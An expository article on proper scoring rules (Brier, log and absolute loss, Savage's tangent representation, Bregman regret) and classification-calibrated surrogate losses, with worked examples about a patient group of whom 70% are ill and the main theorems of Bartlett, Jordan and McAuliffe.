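# Proper Scoring Rules and Classification-Calibrated Losses

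## Estimating a probability and choosing a label

Many prediction problems, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether it will rain tomorrow, have only two possible outcomes. A statistical model can predict either a probability ("the chance of rain is 70%") or a label ("rain"). In both cases, the people who build the model need a loss function, a rule that turns a prediction and the actual outcome into a number, with larger numbers for worse predictions. They fit the model by minimizing its average loss on past cases, so what the model estimates depends on the loss they chose.

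A proper scoring rule is a loss on stated probabilities whose average is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. Minimizing a classification-calibrated loss guarantees only that the prediction falls on the correct side of the boundary between the two labels, and its exact value may not be meaningful. Proper scoring rules developed in weather forecasting and the theory of subjective probability, where they served as payment schemes that reward people for reporting what they really believe. Classification calibration came out of work around 2000 on why support vector machines and boosting classify well, even though these machine-learning methods train on something other than a count of errors.

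Suppose 70% of patients with the same medical measurements have a certain disease. The measurements are the features, x, and the label is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. The true probability, η, is the probability that a case with these features has label 1, so here η = 0.7. A forecaster has to report 0.7, but a classifier only has to output "ill", as it would if η were 0.51 or 0.99.

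Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) state the two tasks in general form in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. Probability estimation means approximating η(x) as well as possible for every x. Classification means finding the region of x in which η(x) exceeds some threshold c, usually one half. Knowing η(x) for every x is enough to find that region for any threshold. Knowing only the region for one half is not enough to distinguish a patient with a probability of 51% from one with a probability of 99%.

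### Loss, risk and regret

Suppose the forecaster states a probability q and pays the squared loss (y − q)², which meteorologists call the Brier score. An ill patient then costs (1 − q)² and a healthy one q². The expected loss for patients whose true probability is η is the conditional risk:

η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q²

For the 70% group this comes to 0.21 at q = 0.7 and to 0.25 at q = 0.9. No report does better than 0.21. That floor is the minimum conditional risk, H(η), which for squared loss equals η(1 − η). Regret is whatever a prediction costs above the floor, so the forecaster who says 0.9 has a regret of 0.04. (For squared loss the regret is always (q − η)², the squared distance from the truth.)

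Labels have a simpler loss, the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average is the error rate. Calling everyone in the group ill gives a conditional risk of 0.3, and calling everyone healthy gives 0.7. The best rule, the Bayes classifier, predicts the positive label when η is above one half and the negative label when η is below it. At exactly one half, either label is optimal. The conditional risk of the Bayes classifier is the smaller of η and 1 − η. Choosing the opposite label gives a regret of |2η − 1|, which is 0.4 for this group.

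One half is the right cut-off only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose a false positive has loss c and a false negative has loss 1 − c. If a patient is ill with probability η, the expected loss is c(1 − η) for the label "ill" and (1 − c)η for "healthy", so "ill" is the better label when η exceeds c. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.1, and the doctor should label a patient ill even if the chance of illness is only 20%.

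Regret is a better measure than raw loss because the lowest achievable loss is rarely zero. Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, points out that an error rate of 0.2 can be excellent where the two classes overlap heavily and very poor where a straight line nearly separates them. In the 70% group, a classifier that is wrong about three patients in ten cannot do any better with these features.

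The discussion so far concerns a single value of η, which is enough for much of the theory. The expected loss over a population is the average of the conditional risks at each x. If the model is flexible enough to fit its prediction at each x separately, minimizing the expected loss means minimizing each conditional risk on its own. A less flexible model, such as a straight line, has to trade off the risk at one x against the risk at another, and can miss the best prediction at every x.

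### Why training uses a surrogate

Even when a classifier is judged by its error rate, gradient descent cannot train it directly on zero-one loss, because that loss is flat except for a single jump. Most classifiers compute a real-valued score v and predict the label from its sign. With the true label y recoded as +1 or −1, the product yv, called the margin, is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Zero-one loss is 1 when the margin is negative and 0 when it is positive. Suppose an ill patient, with y = +1, has a score of −3, and a small change to the model raises it to −2.9. The model has improved a little, but the loss is still 1, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

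That suggests the problem is hard, and results in complexity theory prove it. The standard case is the halfspace, or linear classifier, which predicts the positive label when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. Known algorithms can efficiently find a halfspace that labels every training example correctly, if one exists. Otherwise, finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

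In the worst case, even a rough answer is hard to find. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that even if a very simple rule, a conjunction such as "fever and cough and no rash", is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on 51%. Always guessing the more common label gets at least half of them right. The theorem also holds with 1 − ε in place of 99% and 1/2 + ε in place of 51%, for any constant ε > 0.

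These theorems concern worst-case data and apply only to algorithms that must output a halfspace. Feldman and colleagues note that halfspaces are efficiently learnable when the only noise is labels flipped at random. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reported that there were no NP-hardness results for algorithms free to output any classifier, and that the case for hardness there rested on cryptographic and average-case assumptions.

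Exact minimization of the 0-1 loss is feasible when there are few features. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) gives a method whose running time grows as N to the power D + 1, for N examples and D features. This is manageable with two features, but a thousand patients with ten measurements each would require on the order of 10³³ steps.

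So people train on a surrogate, a different loss that is easier to minimize. The best-known surrogates are margin losses, functions φ(yv) of the margin alone:

- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yv), in support vector machines
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yv)), in logistic regression
- the exponential loss, e^(−yv), in AdaBoost, the most popular early form of boosting

All three surrogate losses are convex. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) explain in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that if the score is linear in the model's parameters, the average surrogate loss is convex in those parameters, so standard optimization methods can find its minimum. They also give a statistical reason to use a surrogate loss, which would hold even with unlimited computing power. Some classes of functions are so rich that a low error count on the training data guarantees nothing about new cases,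 but for some of these classes a low average surrogate loss on the training data does provide a guarantee.

None of this shows that minimizing the surrogate gives a good classifier. That requires a guarantee about where the surrogate's minimum lies. The usual argument was that these curves lie on or above the zero-one loss (the logistic loss after rescaling), so a low surrogate loss implies a low error rate. Lin objected that minimizing an upper bound is quite different from minimizing the zero-one loss itself, especially when the bound is loose. For example, a loss that always equals 1 is also an upper bound on the zero-one loss, but training on it accomplishes nothing.

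### Fisher consistency for probabilities and for labels

Statisticians call such a guarantee Fisher consistency, after Ronald Fisher. A procedure is Fisher consistent if applying it to the whole population gives exactly the quantity sought. For a loss function, this means that the minimizer of the expected loss is the target. Binary prediction has two possible targets, so the property has two versions.

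If the target is the probability, the conditional risk must be lowest at q = η for every η. Buja and colleagues point out that forecasters call this properness. If the target is the label, the minimizer only has to be above one half when η is above one half, and below when η is below. This is Lin's version of the requirement, which Buja and colleagues call weaker. When η is the only minimizer, the minimizer is always on the correct side of one half, but a minimizer on the correct side need not equal η. Classification calibration, as Bartlett and colleagues define it, is essentially the label requirement applied at each value of η separately.

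Absolute loss, |y − q|, shows the difference. It looks like a harmless relative of squared loss, but its conditional risk in the 70% group is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1. A forecaster who wants to minimize absolute loss should announce that every patient in the group is certainly ill. Buja and colleagues accordingly class it as a classification loss, since its minimizer identifies the majority class and not the class probability. The conditional risks for η = 0.7 are as follows, with the label "ill" whenever q is above one half:

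| Stated probability q | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Squared loss has its minimum at the true probability, 0.7, and absolute loss has its minimum at the extreme, 1.0. Zero-one loss is the same for every report above one half, so it gives a forecaster no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.6 or 0.9. In the squared-loss column, reports of 0.4 and 1.0 have the same risk because they are equally far from 0.7, but 0.4 leads to the wrong label and 1.0 to the right one. Minimizing squared loss therefore gives both the right probability and the right label, but away from the minimum, squared loss and zero-one loss can rank two reports differently.

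Whether a classifier should estimate probabilities at all is still disputed, and Buja and colleagues call it "a contentious issue". Log loss (the logistic loss, written in terms of q) is the actual objective for someone who wants probabilities, but only a way to train the classifier for someone who wants labels. For labels alone, estimating probabilities can look like a detour through a harder problem. In Buja and colleagues' view, support vector machines seem to be the only method that truly avoids it.

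### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" has an older meaning in forecasting that has little to do with classification calibration. Under the standard definition, given by Dawid (1982) in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 30% occur 30% of the time in the long run. This frequency calibration is a property of a record of forecasts and outcomes, whereas classification calibration is a property of a loss function and doesn't depend on any forecasts having been made.

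Classification calibration of a loss and calibration of a forecaster in Dawid's sense do not imply each other. For example, minimizing absolute loss always leads to the right label. But if 70% of a group are ill, a forecaster who minimizes it gives each member a 100% probability of illness, and so is badly calibrated in Dawid's sense.

Conversely, a forecaster can be perfectly frequency-calibrated and of no use for telling patients apart. Suppose a new blood test divides 100 patients from the 70% group into 60 whose chance of illness is 90% and 40 whose chance is 40%. These subgroups contain 54 and 16 ill patients, 70 in all. One forecaster ignores the test and says 70% for everybody. The forecasts match the frequencies exactly, but everyone gets the label "ill", 30 of the labels are wrong, and no threshold would separate the patients. A second forecaster uses the test and says 90% or 40%.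 These forecasts match the frequencies just as well, and the resulting labels are wrong for 6 + 16 = 22 patients. For a rare disease, someone who states a base rate of 1% for every patient is perfectly calibrated and has an error rate of only 1%, but finds none of the cases.

DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, calls an expert who is well calibrated but only repeats the prior probability "the useless forecaster". At the other extreme, the perfect forecaster says only 0 or 1 and is always right. DeGroot ranks the calibrated experts between them by refinement. One expert is at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts could reproduce the statistical behaviour of the other's. A decision-maker does at least as well with the more refined expert, whatever the decision. The ranking is partial because, for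 many pairs of experts, neither one's forecasts can reproduce the other's in this way.

The Brier score measures both qualities. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) write it as the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and the refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes among cases with the same forecast. Both hospital forecasters have a calibration score of zero, so the whole difference in their Brier scores comes from their refinement scores, which are 0.21 without the blood test and 0.15 with it.

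Foster and Hart also give an example with the qualities reversed. Rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one, and a forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. The stated probabilities are wrong every time, with a calibration score of 1/16, but thresholding them at one half gives the right label every day. Such forecasts are easy to correct in retrospect by replacing each stated probability with the frequency of rain on the days it was used. The same correction cannot help a forecaster who says 50% every day, because those forecasts do not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

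## Proper scoring rules

Weather forecasts began to include probabilities in 1905, when W. E. Cooke started attaching rough ones to forecasts in Western Australia. According to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*, the American forecaster E. B. Garriott objected that the public wanted its forecasts "in unequivocal terms". It was also unclear how to grade probabilities. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, pointed out that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. Brier called choosing forecasts for their score "playing the system" and proposed a score meant to make it pointless.

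The score is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the kind of weather that occurred and 0 for the others. When the only options are rain and no rain, this is twice the squared loss (y − q)², so it ranges from 0 to 2. In Brier's example, rain fell on three occasions out of ten and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have to give the same probability every time. The best choice is 0.3, which scores 0.42, while 0.2 scores 0.44. Brier reported some early criticism of the score and attributed part of it to forecasters' disappointment at how seldom they could predict rain with any confidence.

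Brier's calculation covers a forecaster who repeats one number and is graded against a known frequency. Border finds the argument hard to follow as a proof of anything more general, though most writers credit Brier with the first strictly proper rule. Replacing Brier's frequency of 3/10 with the probability η supplies the missing step, because the same algebra then shows that the best report is η.

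### The condition on the two halves of a loss

A loss on probabilities consists of two functions, ℓ₁(q) for cases with label 1 and ℓ₀(q) for cases with label 0. The conditional risk of reporting q when the true probability is η is

L(η, q) = η ℓ₁(q) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(q)

The loss is proper if, for every η, the report q = η minimizes the conditional risk, and strictly proper if no other report does. A loss that always equals 1 is proper but not strictly proper, because every report has the same risk. A forecaster cannot lower the expected loss by misreporting under any proper loss, but only a strictly proper loss guarantees that misreporting raises it.

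Suppose ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are smooth. If the conditional risk is lowest at q = η, its slope there must be zero:

η ℓ₁′(η) + (1 − η) ℓ₀′(η) = 0

This has to hold for every η, so it ties the two functions together at every point. Rearranged, and with q written for η, it becomes

−ℓ₁′(q) / (1 − q) = ℓ₀′(q) / q

The common value, w(q), is the weight function, which describes how heavily the loss counts errors at each decision threshold. Buja and colleagues, who trace the result to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, show that a smooth loss is proper exactly when the two sides agree everywhere and w is never negative. This is because the slope of the conditional risk at any report q then simplifies to (q − η)w(q), so as q increases, the risk never rises below η and never falls above it. If w is not identically zero on any interval, the risk has no level stretches and the loss is strictly proper.

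For log loss, ℓ₁(q) = −log q and ℓ₀(q) = −log(1 − q). Both sides of the condition equal 1/(q(1 − q)), so log loss is strictly proper. For squared loss, ℓ₁(q) = (1 − q)² and ℓ₀(q) = q², and both sides equal 2. Absolute loss fails the condition because the left side is 1/(1 − q) and the right side is 1/q, which are equal only at q = 1/2.

In the group of patients of whom 70% are ill, the conditional risks are as follows (with natural logarithms):

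| Stated probability q | Squared loss | Log loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.389 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Expected squared loss and expected log loss are both lowest at a forecast of 0.7, but they penalize exaggeration very differently. Raising the forecast to 1 increases expected squared loss from 0.21 to 0.30, but it makes expected log loss infinite, because three patients in ten are healthy and each incurs a loss of −log 0. Expected absolute loss, as before, keeps falling until the forecast reaches 1.

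Absolute loss is not proper, even though |q − η| is a valid distance between a report q and the true probability η. Buja and colleagues point out that the forecaster's loss is not this distance. The loss has to be computed from the label y, because nobody observes η, and the average of |y − q| is not |η − q|. The average of (y − q)² is also larger than (η − q)², but only by η(1 − η), which does not depend on q.

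Absolute and squared loss belong to the family |y − q|ʳ, in which the condition holds only for r = 2. For the 70% group, the best report is about 0.60 with r = 3, which is too close to 0.5, and about 0.84 with r = 1.5, which is too far from it. Any change from r = 2 makes the loss improper, but a small change barely moves the best report, which is still 0.698 at r = 2.01.

Zero-one loss has a jump, so the slope test does not apply. Every report on the correct side of one half gives the same, lowest conditional risk. The truthful report is one of these, so zero-one loss is proper, but it is not strictly proper because other reports do equally well. For the 70% group, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same conditional risk as 0.7.

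### One concave curve fixes the whole loss

The condition above implies that ℓ₁ determines ℓ₀ up to a constant. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2018) credits the statistician Leonard Savage with a further result, which recovers both functions from a single curve, the minimum conditional risk H(η).

To see how, hold the report q fixed and let the true probability η vary. The conditional risk ηℓ₁(q) + (1 − η)ℓ₀(q) is then a straight line in η, running from ℓ₀(q) at η = 0 to ℓ₁(q) at η = 1. Each possible report has its own line. Now draw the curve H(η) on the same axes. No line can pass below it, because H(η) is the lowest risk that any report achieves at η. If the loss is proper, the line for report q also touches the curve at η = q, where q is the truthful report. A line that touches a smooth curve at one point and never goes below it is the tangent at that point, so

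L(η, q) = H(q) + (η − q) H′(q)

A curve that lies on or below all its tangents is concave, meaning it bends downwards like an arch. The minimum conditional risk of a proper loss is therefore always concave.

The argument also runs backwards. Take any smooth concave curve H and define a loss by the tangent formula. Setting η to 1 and then to 0 gives its two halves:

ℓ₁(q) = H(q) + (1 − q) H′(q)

ℓ₀(q) = H(q) − q H′(q)

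The tangents of a concave curve never cross below it, so reporting η truthfully is always optimal and the loss is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the loss is strictly proper. (At η = 0 and η = 1 Reid and Williamson need one more condition, which says roughly that mistakes about events that never happen carry no penalty. Log loss satisfies it even though it is unbounded, because −q log q goes to zero with q.)

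This makes new proper losses easy to produce. The function η(1 − η) gives squared loss, and the entropy −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) gives log loss. The function 2√(η(1 − η)) gives ℓ₁(q) = √((1 − q)/q) and ℓ₀(q) = √(q/(1 − q)). Buja and colleagues call this boosting loss, because the exponential loss used in AdaBoost takes this form on the probability scale.

For zero-one loss, the minimum conditional risk H(η) is the smaller of η and 1 − η, a tent-shaped curve with its peak at η = 1/2. All reports above one half share one line, the right-hand slope of the tent, so zero-one loss does not distinguish between them. Absolute loss has the same H, but its line for a report of 0.7 falls from 0.7 at η = 0 to 0.3 at η = 1 and touches the tent only at the peak, so at η = 0.7 it is well above the minimum. Two different losses can thus have the same H, but H determines a proper loss, apart from the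 choice of line at any kink.

### Regret as a gap between curve and tangent

In the picture, regret is the vertical gap at η between the tangent drawn at q and the curve:

L(η, q) − H(η) = H(q) + (η − q) H′(q) − H(η)

Under squared loss, the tangent at 0.9 runs from 0.81 at η = 0 to 0.01 at η = 1. At η = 0.7, the tangent's height is 0.25 and the curve's is 0.21, so reporting 0.9 for the 70% group has a regret of 0.04, the gap between them.

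Mathematicians call such a gap a Bregman divergence. The usual definition starts from a convex function f, one that bends upwards, and measures how far f at one point lies above its tangent from another:

D(η, q) = f(η) − f(q) − (η − q) f′(q)

With f = −H this is the regret. For squared loss it is the squared distance again, (η − q)². For log loss it is

η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q))

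which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of the cost of using the wrong distribution. Unlike a distance, it depends on the direction. Reporting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 has a regret of 0.154, and reporting 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 has one of 0.116.

The two divergences differ most for rare events. If a disease has a true probability of 1% and a doctor estimates 0.1%, the squared-loss regret is 0.000081, the same as for an estimate of 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. The log-loss regret is 0.014 for the first error and 0.00016 for the second, nearly ninety times smaller. For small errors, Buja and colleagues approximate the regret as ½w(η)(q − η)², where w = −H″ is the curvature of H. A loss therefore penalizes small errors more heavily where its H curve bends more sharply, and the entropy curve of log loss bends ever more sharply towards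 0 and 1.

Concavity also implies that when a test splits a group of patients, as the blood test did with the 70% group, the average of H over the subgroups cannot exceed H at their overall mean. A truthful forecaster therefore never expects to do worse by using the test, under any proper loss. The blood test lowered the Brier score, and it also lowers the expected log loss from 0.611 to 0.464.

### Paying for honest forecasts

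The statistician I. J. Good approached the problem from the theory of rational behaviour. In a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, he suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. The lecture appeared in print in 1952 and again as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. In Border's presentation, Good's rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. This is log loss with the sign reversed, and Good proved that it is strictly proper.

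John McCarthy stated the general theorem without proof in *Measures of the Value of Information* (1956). Scores there are payments to be maximized, so the relevant function is convex instead of concave. A payment rule is strictly proper when it comes from the slopes of a strictly convex function. Border's proof uses the tangent argument for any finite number of outcomes. For a fixed report, the expected payment is linear in the true probabilities. The truthful report attains the maximum of these linear functions, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

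In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled asking how to pay a weatherman who can also run experiments at his own expense. The payment should encourage honest forecasts and also lead the weatherman to run exactly the experiments the client would run if the client were paying for them. The answer was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather. A farmer, for instance, could promise to take the best action given the forecast and hand over the resulting profit in return for a fixed price. The weatherman would then lose money by misleading the farmer, and would pay for a new measurement only when it was worth its cost. The side bet's payoff depends on the weather but not on the forecast, so it adds one constant to ℓ₁ and another to ℓ₀, which tilts H without changing its curvature.

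According to the same letter, the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper that affected the case of just two kinds of weather. McCarthy had lost interest by then and "never understood exactly what was at issue". *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used convex analysis to generalize the characterization. The tangent formula comes from Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*, published the same year.

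All these schemes assume a forecaster who cares only about the expected payment. A forecaster who dislikes risk will report a probability that differs from their true belief. Suppose the payment is 1 − (y − q)² and the forecaster's satisfaction grows as the square root of the money. With a true belief of 0.7, the best report is then about 0.65, because moving towards one half makes the two possible payments more equal. Savage discussed the difficulty informally. If the client knows how the forecaster values money, the client can correct for this exactly by choosing payments whose value to the forecaster, rather than their amount, follows a proper rule. Clients seldom know this in practice. The problem does not arise when people fit a model by minimizing its average loss.

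### Must a measure of accuracy be strictly proper?

Philosophers use the same mathematics, without payments, to assess the accuracy of beliefs. They call a degree of belief a credence, and a set of credences coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability. If the aim of belief is accuracy, there should be some measure of how far a credence is from the truth, and any loss on probabilities is a candidate. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, in *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006), and James M. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), gave reasons to think that only strictly proper losses qualify.

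In outline, the argument has two premises:

1. For every coherent set of credences, there is some possible evidence to which it is the rational response.
2. It is not rational to hold a set of credences if, by its own probabilities, some alternative has an expected accuracy at least as high.

Together they imply that the accuracy measure must be strictly proper, meaning that when expected accuracy is calculated from any coherent set of credences, it is higher for those credences than for any alternative. Absolute loss fails this requirement. Suppose a doctor knows only that 70% of patients like this one are ill. The doctor should surely have a credence of 0.7 that the patient is ill, but calculated from that credence, the expected absolute loss is lower for a credence of 1. A doctor who measured accuracy by absolute loss would therefore have a reason to move from 0.7 to 1 without any new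 evidence.

Greaves and Wallace used self-recommendation to defend conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, which replaces each credence with the probability conditional on what one has learned. If every coherent credence recommends only itself, the plan to conditionalize has higher expected accuracy than any other plan. Otherwise, the best plan is to conditionalize and then adopt whatever credence the result recommends.

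Absolute loss is hard to defend as a measure of inaccuracy, although Patrick Maher argued in 2002, against an earlier version of Joyce's argument, that the absolute difference between credence and truth is a natural measure and that Joyce had given no good reason to exclude it. The idea of closeness to the truth does not favour an exponent of 2 over an exponent of 1. But in a fair lottery with three tickets, one of which must win, credences of one third in each ticket have a total absolute loss of 4/3, whichever ticket wins, while credences of zero in every ticket have a total of 1. By this measure, someone would be more accurate if they were certain that each ticket will lose, even though they know that one of them will win. Squared loss favours the credences of one third, which have a total of 2/3, over the credences of zero, which have a total of 1.

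One objection to Premise 1 is that it protects only coherent credences. A doctor might have a credence of 0.7 that a patient is ill and 0.5 that the patient is not. If the doctor weights the two squared losses by these numbers, the best report for "ill" is 0.58, not 0.7. The measure was chosen so that coherent believers rate their own credences as best, with no such guarantee for incoherent ones. Joyce replies that a person can know the objective chances, and the rational credences then equal those chances. The chances can be 0.7 and 0.3 but not 0.7 and 0.5. This explains the asymmetry, but it assumes that chances are probabilities and that credences must follow them. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who wants to derive coherence from accuracy, but it matters much less to someone who already accepts that credences should be probabilities and only wants to know how to score them.

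One can also reject premise 2. The doctor might stay at 0.7 because the evidence supports it, and consider it irrelevant that certainty has a lower expected loss. That position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that the measure captures the aim of belief, which was the reason for having a measure.

A narrower doubt is that the intuition behind premise 2 seems to support only plain properness, because a believer has no reason to switch to an alternative that is merely as good in expectation. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Benjamin Levinstein answered this in *Strict Propriety is Weak* (2021) by showing that a proper measure is strictly proper if it adds up over propositions and always improves when a credence moves closer to the truth. The slope formula shows why in the smooth two-outcome case. A tie between 0.7 and 0.8 at η = 0.7 requires w to be zero between them. But then ℓ₁ is flat there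 too, so moving from 0.7 to 0.8 about a patient who is in fact ill would not improve accuracy, which violates the second condition. Zero-one loss also violates that condition, which is why it has ties.

Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves infinitely many measures, and these can rank the same people differently. Suppose two patients are both ill. One doctor gave each a 30% probability of being ill, and another gave 99% to the first and 5% to the second. The second doctor does better on total squared loss (0.90 against 0.98), but the first does better on total log loss (2.41 against 3.01). McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* argues for log loss on the ground that no other proper measure depends only on the probability given to what happened. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had proved this for differentiable measures, and McCutcheon shows that differentiability is unnecessary.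 The result requires at least three possible outcomes. With two, the probability of what happened determines the probability of the other outcome, so every proper loss meets the condition.

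## Classification calibration

A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of a score v only needs a loss whose conditional risk is lowest on the correct side of zero. For a margin loss φ, the conditional risk is

C(η, v) = η φ(v) + (1 − η) φ(−v)

H(η) is again the lowest value that any score can reach. Bartlett and colleagues compare it with H⁻(η), the lowest value that scores on the wrong side can reach. When η is above one half, the wrong side consists of zero and all negative scores. When η is below one half, it consists of zero and all positive scores. The loss is classification-calibrated if

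H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2

For the hinge loss and the group of patients of whom 70% are ill, the conditional risk of a score v between −1 and 1 is 1 − 0.4v. The risk falls to 0.6 at v = 1 and rises after that, so the minimum, H(0.7), is 0.6. The lowest risk on the wrong side is 1, at v = 0, which is why any score on that side has a risk at least 0.4 above the minimum. The definition sets no condition at η = 1/2, where either label is optimal.

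A score of 0 counts as wrong because any label a classifier assigns to it would be wrong for one of two groups. Swapping the two labels turns η into 1 − η and v into −v without changing the risk, so if 0 were an optimal score for the 70% group, it would also be optimal for a group in which 30% are ill.

The definition compares lowest values rather than the signs of the best scores because a best score may not exist. For example, the artificial loss φ(v) = 1/(1 + v²) has conditional risk 1/(1 + v²) for every η, which goes to zero as v goes to plus or minus infinity. No finite score is best, so a rule about the sign of the best finite score could not be applied. But H⁻ and H are both zero, so the loss correctly fails the definition.

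### Related conditions

Several researchers arrived at similar conditions within a few years. Lin, who required only that the minimizer have the right sign, proved that a margin loss meets this requirement if φ(v) is less than φ(−v) for every positive v and φ has a nonzero slope at 0. The proof takes two lines. The slope of the conditional risk at v = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is not zero, so 0 is not the best score. And since

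C(η, v) − C(η, −v) = (2η − 1)(φ(v) − φ(−v))

a positive score always beats its mirror image when η is above one half. Convexity plays no part in the argument. It does assume that a best score exists, although Lin allows it to be infinite.

In *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, Zhang (2004) was concerned that the best score may not be unique and that a real model usually only gets close to the minimum. Zhang therefore also required, for convex losses, that the regret of a score of 0, φ(0) − H(η), grow at least as fast as some power of the distance between η and one half. This regret is 2|η − 1/2| for the hinge loss and 4(η − 1/2)² for the squared loss (1 − v)², so both meet this condition. Bartlett and colleagues later reached the same conclusion about consistency without the growth condition.

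The third version is in Steinwart (2005), *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*. Steinwart calls a continuous loss admissible if every minimizer of the conditional risk, infinite ones included, has the right sign. Admissibility is clearly necessary for a classifier to work on any data, and Steinwart found that for continuous losses it is also sufficient.

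Terminology still varies. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "Fisher consistency" for the sign condition and "classification calibration" for an inequality that bounds the regret in classification error by the regret in surrogate loss. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) points out that the two notions coincide for convex margin losses, so the difference seldom matters for the usual losses.

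### Why the gap is enough

The definition concerns one value of η at a time, but a classifier has to work on a whole population. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a nonnegative margin loss is classification-calibrated if and only if, for every population, any sequence of classifiers whose expected surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has an error rate that approaches its minimum. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) calls this population-level property Bayes-consistency.

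Necessity takes only one kind of patient. Suppose the gap is missing at η = 0.7. Then there are scores of zero or below whose conditional risk comes as close as one likes to H(0.7). In a population where every patient has the same features and a 70% chance of being ill, give everyone these scores, one after another. The expected surrogate loss goes to its minimum, but the classifier keeps calling everyone healthy, and its error rate stays at 0.7 when it could be 0.3. (If the classifier labels a score of 0 as "ill", the 30% group provides the counterexample.)

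For the other direction, suppose that the gap H⁻(η) − H(η) is positive everywhere except at one half. Both functions are continuous, so the gap can be close to zero only when η is close to one half. Now choose a small tolerance ε and divide the patients into two groups:

- For some patients, η is so close to one half that a wrong label has a regret |2η − 1| of at most ε. Together they add at most ε to the regret in error rate.
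- For all the others, the gap is at least some positive number δ. Each wrong label in this group therefore puts the conditional risk at least δ above its minimum. If the surrogate regret of the whole population is r, these wrong labels can affect at most a fraction r/δ of the population.

Since a wrong label never has a regret above 1, it follows that

regret in error rate ≤ ε + r/δ

As r goes to zero, the right-hand side goes to ε, which can be arbitrarily small. Since δ depends on the loss and ε but not on the population, the guarantee holds for any population. Bartlett and colleagues use a sharper inequality, which also gives the best possible rate.

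For a calibrated loss, a surrogate loss near its minimum implies an error rate near its minimum, but the converse is false. A classifier that gives every patient a score of 0.01 or −0.01, always with the right sign, has the lowest possible error rate, but its hinge loss is far from the minimum. The theorem also assumes that the classifier can be any function of the features. If the decision boundary must be a straight line, the line with the lowest surrogate loss may not be the one with the fewest errors, even when the loss is calibrated.

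Bartlett and colleagues show that every classification-calibrated loss, when multiplied by a suitable constant, lies on or above the zero-one loss. Otherwise φ would come arbitrarily close to zero at scores of zero or below, and for patients who are certainly ill these wrong scores would be as good as any others. The property used in the old "upper bound" argument is therefore necessary, up to scale, but the constant loss showed that it is not sufficient.

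### A slope test for convex losses

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex margin loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and its slope there is negative, so checking calibration for these losses doesn't require computing H⁻ or H.

This is sufficient because, when η is above one half, the conditional risk is convex in v and has negative slope (2η − 1)φ′(0) at v = 0. A small increase in v from 0 therefore lowers the risk below φ(0), its value at v = 0, so H(η) < φ(0). No negative v gives a risk below φ(0), because a convex function never falls below its tangent, and the tangent at v = 0 is above φ(0) for negative v. Hence H⁻(η) = φ(0). The argument for η below one half is symmetric.

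φ fails the test if it is differentiable at 0 but its slope there is zero or positive. When η is above one half, the same tangent then shows that no score on the correct, positive side has a risk below φ(0), the risk of a score of 0, so the gap disappears.

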